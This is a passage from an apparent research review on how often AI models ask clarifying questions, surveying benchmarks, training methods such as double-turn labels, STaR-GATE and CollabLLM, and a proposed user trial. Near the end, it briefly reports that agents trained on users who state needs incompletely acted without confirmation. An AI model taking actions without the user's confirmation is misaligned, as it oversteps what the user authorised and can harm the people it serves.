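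The record greatly reduced repeated questions. When GPT-6 Astra reviewed its questions in the telecoms tasks without a stored record, 36% of a set of checked questions about the phone line were repeats. Letting the model see more of the recent conversation reduced this to 18%, and keeping the record reduced it to 1%. OpenAI's May 2026 update to ChatGPT also aimed partly to reduce the need for users to repeat context, by letting paying users' chats draw more effectively on past conversations, files and email.

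A model can also become too confident that it already knows the answer. In the shopping tasks, the reviewing agent often treated the options on a product page as the shopper's preferences. A page may list every waist size in stock, but the agent still doesn't know which one the shopper wears. Almost 95% of the questions it dropped were about something the shopper had kept private. With a stricter rule for dropping questions, three GPT models raised their reward from 40.0 to 45.2. The rule seemed to do harm in early retail tests, though that result was uncertain, so the researchers used it only for shopping.

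### A problem of certain products and models

There is little sign that assistants in general have gone from asking too little to asking too much. Coding agents in SWE-chat stopped to clarify in only about 3% of turns. In *iPrefBench*, even the best model asked for only 44.3% of the details it could not have found elsewhere. The shopping agents in *Ask Less, Ask Better* wasted some questions and failed to ask many useful ones, so they learned just 31% of the shoppers' private requirements even when they could ask as much as they liked.

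The same model can ask questions often in one kind of task and rarely in another. Llama 4 Maverick sent 3.4 messages with optional questions per session in the airline tasks but only 0.2 in the shopping tasks. Llama 3.3 did the reverse, with fewer than 0.1 in the airline tasks and 1.9 in shopping. These counts alone don't show which rate was right, but they make it hard to say that either model generally asks too much.

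Not all users want fewer opening questions, either. In *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user who liked the questions in deep research asked for them as an option in Codex, the company's coding agent. One post is weak evidence, but OpenAI has also continued to add such questions where they seem useful. When it introduced templates for generating images in September 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT might ask questions to refine the request.

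To show a general overcorrection, researchers would need to give successive models the same clear requests and find that needless questions had become more common. OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.5 Instant implies that the previous model asked too many unnecessary follow-up questions. But the company published no rate for either model, and the statement could be true if the new model only made fewer offers of further help at the end of its replies.

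## Whether models trained to ask more serve users better

Retraining a model is the most direct way to choose between the two explanations. If developers change the training signal so that the model asks more clarifying questions, and its users do better, then the old signal was flawed. If users do worse, the low rate was closer to right. For the test to work, the original and retrained models must differ only in the training signal, because extra training can also make a model more knowledgeable or more pleasant to use.

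### Labelling a question by its outcome

Zhang, Knox and Choi suspected that single-turn labels teach models to guess, so they tested a replacement, which they call double-turn preferences. It judges each reply by how the conversation turns out:

1. The model drafts several replies to a request, such as six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Several users, who expect different answers, reply to each clarifying question.
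3. The model uses each reply to write an answer.
4. Each draft scores the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.
5. DPO trains the model towards the higher-scoring drafts.

Suppose ten people ask "Who played Annie?" Five mean the 1982 film, four the 2014 film and one the 1999 film. One draft answers with the 1982 actress, and another asks which film the user means. Raters who see only these two messages might prefer the direct answer by seven to three. Under double-turn labels, the direct answer satisfies five people. If the model knows the casts of the 1982 and 2014 films, the question satisfies nine once they reply, so it is preferred. But if the model knows only the 1982 cast, both drafts satisfy five people, and the direct answer wins the tie. The label therefore depends partly on whether the model can use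 the user's reply.

Except in its rule for ties, this method ignores the time users spend answering a question. If nine of the ten people meant the 1982 film and the model knew all three casts, asking would score ten and guessing nine, even though nine people would have answered a question they didn't need. In the earlier chat example, a question took 15 seconds of the user's time and a wrong guess took 45, so the model should ask only if the additional users satisfied make up at least a third of everyone making the request. A gain of four users in ten would meet that threshold, but the gain of one in ten in the film example would not.

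Zhang, Knox and Choi used simulated users, one for each answer that annotators had recorded for a question. They trained three small open models and tested them on 1,960 factual questions, about 60% of them ambiguous. They also trained comparison versions with an existing reward model built from 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a model misses expected answers or gives unexpected ones. Brackets show how often a model asked a clarifying question when it had a choice.

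| Version | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses, before preference training | 21.3 (12%) | 28.2 (40%) | 20.3 (43%) |
| Chooses, double-turn labels | 24.3 (56%) | 29.1 (57%) | 24.6 (61%) |

Models trained on double-turn labels scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than those trained on single-turn labels, but both versions always ask a question and take two turns, so the gain comes from better questions rather than more of them. The comparison also gives the new method an advantage, because its labels came from the same kind of factual question as the test, while the existing reward model was built for general conversation.

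The last two rows are more relevant to the clarification rate. Double-turn training made all three models ask more often, and their scores rose by 0.9 to 4.3 points. The models averaged about 1.6 turns per question. The researchers did not use single-turn labels to train a model that could choose between asking and answering, so the experiment does not show that such labels would have lowered the rate.

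The models learned little about when a question was ambiguous. Llama 2's decisions about whether to ask matched the human ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate and about 60% for asking about every question. It was better at recognising clear questions that it could answer correctly without help, scoring 61.9% against 55.4% for random decisions. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that the model tends to ask when it can use the reply, which matters more for the final answer than whether people call the question ambiguous.

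Always asking also helped on clear questions, which is suspicious. With double-turn labels, Llama 2 scored 38.3 on these questions when it always asked, compared with 25.4 when it answered directly. This may be because the simulated user knew the expected answer. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but a reply could still give a hint. A user who knows that the answer is Paris might say that the city is in France. Real users ask factual questions because they don't know the answer, so they would give fewer hints.

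### Better questions and more questions

Several other training methods also reward questions for the information they elicit, but their main results mostly compare one model that asks questions with another. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral 7B to ask about preferences before helping with everyday requests, such as recommending a book. A second model played invented users, and GPT-4, which could see each user's description, wrote an ideal answer for them. For each pairing of a user and a request, the researchers simulated ten conversations and trained the model on the one that made the ideal answer most probable.

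After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of requests. Both models had asked questions first, so this result cannot show that asking works better than guessing what the user wants. Much of the gain may not come from the trained model's questions. When the original model wrote answers from the trained model's conversations, its win rate peaked at 57% and then fell to 50%. The trained model seems to have learned mainly to use what people told it.

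The researchers also found that when they trained the model only on questions, without the final answers, it lost its ability to answer and produced worse results with each round. In *TO-GATE*, Dou and Liu (2025) tried to reduce irrelevant questions by also training the model away from the least useful conversations. They report a 9.32% improvement over earlier methods, but language models again judged the results.

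Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, took professional writing tasks and hid the procedure an expert would follow and the format the result should have. They trained a small Qwen model by rewarding it whenever it asked about this hidden information. Three human annotators then compared 30 pairs of outputs from this model and OpenAI's o3-mini. They preferred the trained model's questions in 62% of comparisons and o3-mini's in 20%. For the final outlines, the figures were 50% and 22%.

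The annotators judged how inspiring each question would be in a brainstorming session, but they didn't have to answer any. This matters because some questions ask users to do the work they wanted the model to do. When asked to plan Year 2 maths lessons, the trained model asked, "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework" that adapts to the pupils. The simulated user could answer because it had an expert's procedure to draw on, but a teacher who wanted help with that problem might not be able to.

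The automatic scores do include a comparison with not asking. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained model's questions raised the score from 0.46 to 0.83 in social science and from 0.41 to 0.53 in technology. GPT-4o wrote the final text in both conditions, so the difference comes from the information gained by asking. Questions can therefore help a lot when the user has the missing information and the result depends on it.

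Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, introduced AskBench, a test in which language models remove or blur details in exam questions and list what is missing. They used such lists to train another small Qwen model. Before the last turn of a conversation, its rewards were:

| Model's message | Reward |
|---|---|
| A final answer given too early | −2.0 |
| A question about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
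| A question about some of them | 0.8 |
| A question about all of them | 1.0 |

On the last turn, the model earned 1 point for a correct answer, lost 1 for a wrong answer, and lost 2 for asking another question. Accuracy on the incomplete exam questions rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. The share of answers that the model gave only after obtaining every missing detail rose from 21.4% to 67.9%.

Part of the accuracy gain probably comes from better exam performance in general. After training, the model also answered 93.6% of the complete medical questions correctly, up from 65.3%, although those questions needed no clarification. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, answered 56.7% of the incomplete questions correctly, though it had obtained every missing detail for only 12.4% of its answers. Its guesses were nearly as accurate as the trained model's better-informed answers. That fits the view that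 guessing is often good enough, although multiple-choice options can make a missing detail easier to guess.

The trained model also asked more unnecessary questions. On IN3, the test of vague instructions mentioned earlier, it asked for clarification on 94.1% of the vague tasks, up from 64.7%, but answered only 62.5% of the clear tasks directly, down from 100%. These percentages fit a sample of just 17 vague and 8 clear tasks, so the drop may amount to three tasks. Still, this training is likely to cause over-asking, because every request in it had been altered to need a question or, in a second version, a correction.

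### Including the question cost

A developer can discourage over-asking by penalizing the model for some questions during training. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this for coding and research agents in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*. The agent received no penalty for a question that the simulated user could answer from the original, detailed instructions. It lost 0.1 points for a question that the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for one that required extra work, such as inspecting the code.

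They then tested the agents on vague requests to find the relevant part of a program. Agents trained with the penalties required little effort from the user in 75.6% of sessions, compared with 37.8% for agents trained without them. A session also failed this standard if the agent gave a wrong solution without asking, so an agent could not easily score well by never asking questions. Agents trained with the penalties also did slightly better at the task, scoring 56.3 out of 100 compared with 53.4.

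Fixed penalties still don't account for differences in how much users mind questions. Berant and colleagues address this with steerable policies, which take the penalties as part of the model's input. A developer could set a high penalty per word and a low one per question for a driver who can't read a long answer, and do the reverse for someone who wants to avoid a long exchange.

To train the model, the researchers simulated 192 conversations for each request and possible reading, with different penalties. They grouped the conversations by what the assistant did, such as answering at once or asking first. They averaged each group's reward over all the readings so that a group wouldn't score well just because the assistant had guessed one reading correctly. They then trained the model on examples from the group with the highest average.

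The next table shows how often three models asked clarifying questions about factual requests. The Gemini models received the penalties in their prompts but had no special training.

| Penalty per question, in points of accuracy | Trained model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.8% | 23.6% | 33.9% |
| 2 | 42.7% | 34.2% | 29.8% |
| 20 | 18.3% | 49.6% | 22.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the penalty for asking rose, when it should have asked fewer. Gemini 3 Flash did ask fewer, but it cut back less than the trained model did.

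The trained model's decisions on individual requests were less reliable than these averages suggest. For some requests, raising the penalty from 0 to 20 changed whether the model should ask. The model made the right change in only 45% of those cases, and in 62% in a second test with financial documents. Its training also weighted all readings of a request equally, which tends to exaggerate the benefit of asking.

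In a product, users could set the penalties themselves, or the developer could estimate them from how often each user answers or skips questions. Berant and colleagues leave this to future work. Prompt tuning like Dutta and colleagues' can reduce needless questions without retraining, but it gives every user the same policy unless the developer adds a way to adjust it for each user.

### Tests with real people

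In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested their training method on both people and simulated users. During training, they scored each reply by simulating the next two turns three times, with GPT-4o-mini as the user. The score combined task success, conversation length and a language model's rating of how interactive the assistant was. They used these scores to train Llama 3.1 8B.

The training made the model ask more clarifying questions, both useful and needless. In a test of questions about short passages, the original model asked for clarification on about 16% of the ambiguous questions and the trained model on about 53%. On clear questions, the rate rose from about 10% to 28%. If one question in ten were ambiguous, the trained model would ask for clarification on about 5 ambiguous questions and 25 clear ones in every 100.

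In the study with people, 201 online workers each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. The researchers randomly assigned each worker one of three assistants: the original model, the original model prompted to ask more questions, or the trained model. Compared with the original, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. Among its users, 56.9% gave their document one of the top ratings, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original.

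The prompted assistant was the slowest. The reported time savings imply that it took about 6% longer than the original, and one worker complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". One user of the trained model also had to repeat information, but that model saved time overall, so how much time questions add depends heavily on how the model asks them.

The design favored an assistant that asks questions, however. Workers had to complete at least eight exchanges, so they could not finish early even if the assistant wrote a good draft at once. They also made notes beforehand about what they wanted. The researchers told them not to paste all the notes into the chat at once, and to make an effort to answer the assistant's questions. Users therefore had useful information to share and a reason to share it when asked.

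The workers rated their own documents as soon as they had finished, and Zheng and colleagues found that people may examine a result less carefully after answering questions. The trained model had also learned to offer suggestions and keep the conversation efficient, so its questions may explain only part of the improvement.

*DiscoverLLM* (2026) reports a smaller study, also with a minimum of eight turns, in which 75 participants wrote stories, poems or personal essays. Users of the trained assistant were more satisfied and spent less time than users of the alternatives. But if the groups were equal in size, the differences in high ratings came to only a few people. Of the trained assistant's users, 84% (21 of 25) gave the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% (20) for the original model and 72% (18) for a prompted version.

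### Whether simulated training carries over

A simulated user can answer at once, has a set goal and isn't inconvenienced by questions. Each of these features may make questions look more useful than they are in practice. Real people also make mistakes when they answer, as the shopping study found. But simulated users can make questions look less useful, as when those in PersonaCUABench made up travel dates.

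In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else constant. One simulated user was an ordinary language model instructed to play a person. For another, they fine-tuned the model on real people's messages from WildChat. They then compared the assistants in pairs in a study with 283 people.

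The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. It had learned to earn higher scores from its simulated partner, but people did not notice an improvement. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulated user won 58.1%. Using a larger role-playing model did not help in a further automated test, so making the models that play users more capable is unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

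These assistants handled general conversation, so the result does not show that training to ask clarifying questions fails with real people. Wu and colleagues used a role-playing model in training and still found benefits. But the result with general assistants is a good reason to discount gains that appear only with a role-playing user, such as the 72% in STaR-GATE and the accuracy gain in AskBench.

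Training agents with less forthcoming simulated users does not necessarily make them ask more questions. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes agents trained to serve people who state their needs incompletely. The researchers saw trained agents act without confirmation, which they warn could harm the users they wanted to help.

### A decisive trial

A decisive trial would change only the labels and involve real users. Zhang, Knox and Choi came close to changing only the labels, but their users were simulated. Wu and colleagues changed much more than the labels, though they did use real people.

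The developer would train two versions of one current model on the same requests and candidate replies. For version A, raters would label the assistant's next message as usual. For version B, the people who wrote the requests would answer any clarifying questions, see the results and then choose between the candidate replies. A third version, trained to state its assumption instead of asking, would show whether that simpler remedy works equally well.

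Users would bring their own tasks, so they would care about the result without an incentive like the £0.20 bonus that Zheng and colleagues offered for careful answers to invented problems. They could leave at any time. Each would get one version at random and keep it for several weeks, because people may learn to write clearer requests or start ignoring the questions.

Most requests are clear, so the versions would often respond in the same way, and a simple comparison of all requests would hide the effect. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of users needed in each group is roughly

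n = 7.8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Suppose version B asks and version A guesses on one request in ten, and that asking raises success on those requests from 60% to 70%. Overall success would rise by only one point, say from 70% to 71%, and the trial would need about 33,000 users per group. The developer could instead have both versions draft a reply to every request but show only one. Comparing users on the first request where one version asks and the other answers would take only about 350 users per group.

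Researchers should mainly measure whether users got what they needed. For code, they could check whether the change was still in the project two weeks later. For a report, they could ask whether the user had relied on it or had to redo it. A random sample of users could also write down what they wanted before seeing any reply, so that an outside reviewer could compare the result with it. The other users should not do this, because writing down a goal may itself make the request clearer.

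The trial should also record the total time users spend reading, answering, waiting and making corrections. It should measure satisfaction twice, right after the task and about a week later, when hidden mistakes have had time to appear. The analysis must include people who leave after being asked a question. If the researchers counted only completed conversations, version B could look better just because it had driven away its least patient users.

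If version B's users succeeded more often, spent no more time and were still more satisfied a week later, the single-turn labels would be the cause of a clarification rate that is too low. If they succeeded no more often and spent longer, the low rate would be closer to right for those tasks. The researchers should report quick questions, long documents and agent tasks separately, since the answer could differ.

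Users might also succeed more often with version B but still prefer version A a week later. That preference would mean little if they never noticed version A's errors, so the researchers should show a sample of these users those errors and ask again which version they prefer.
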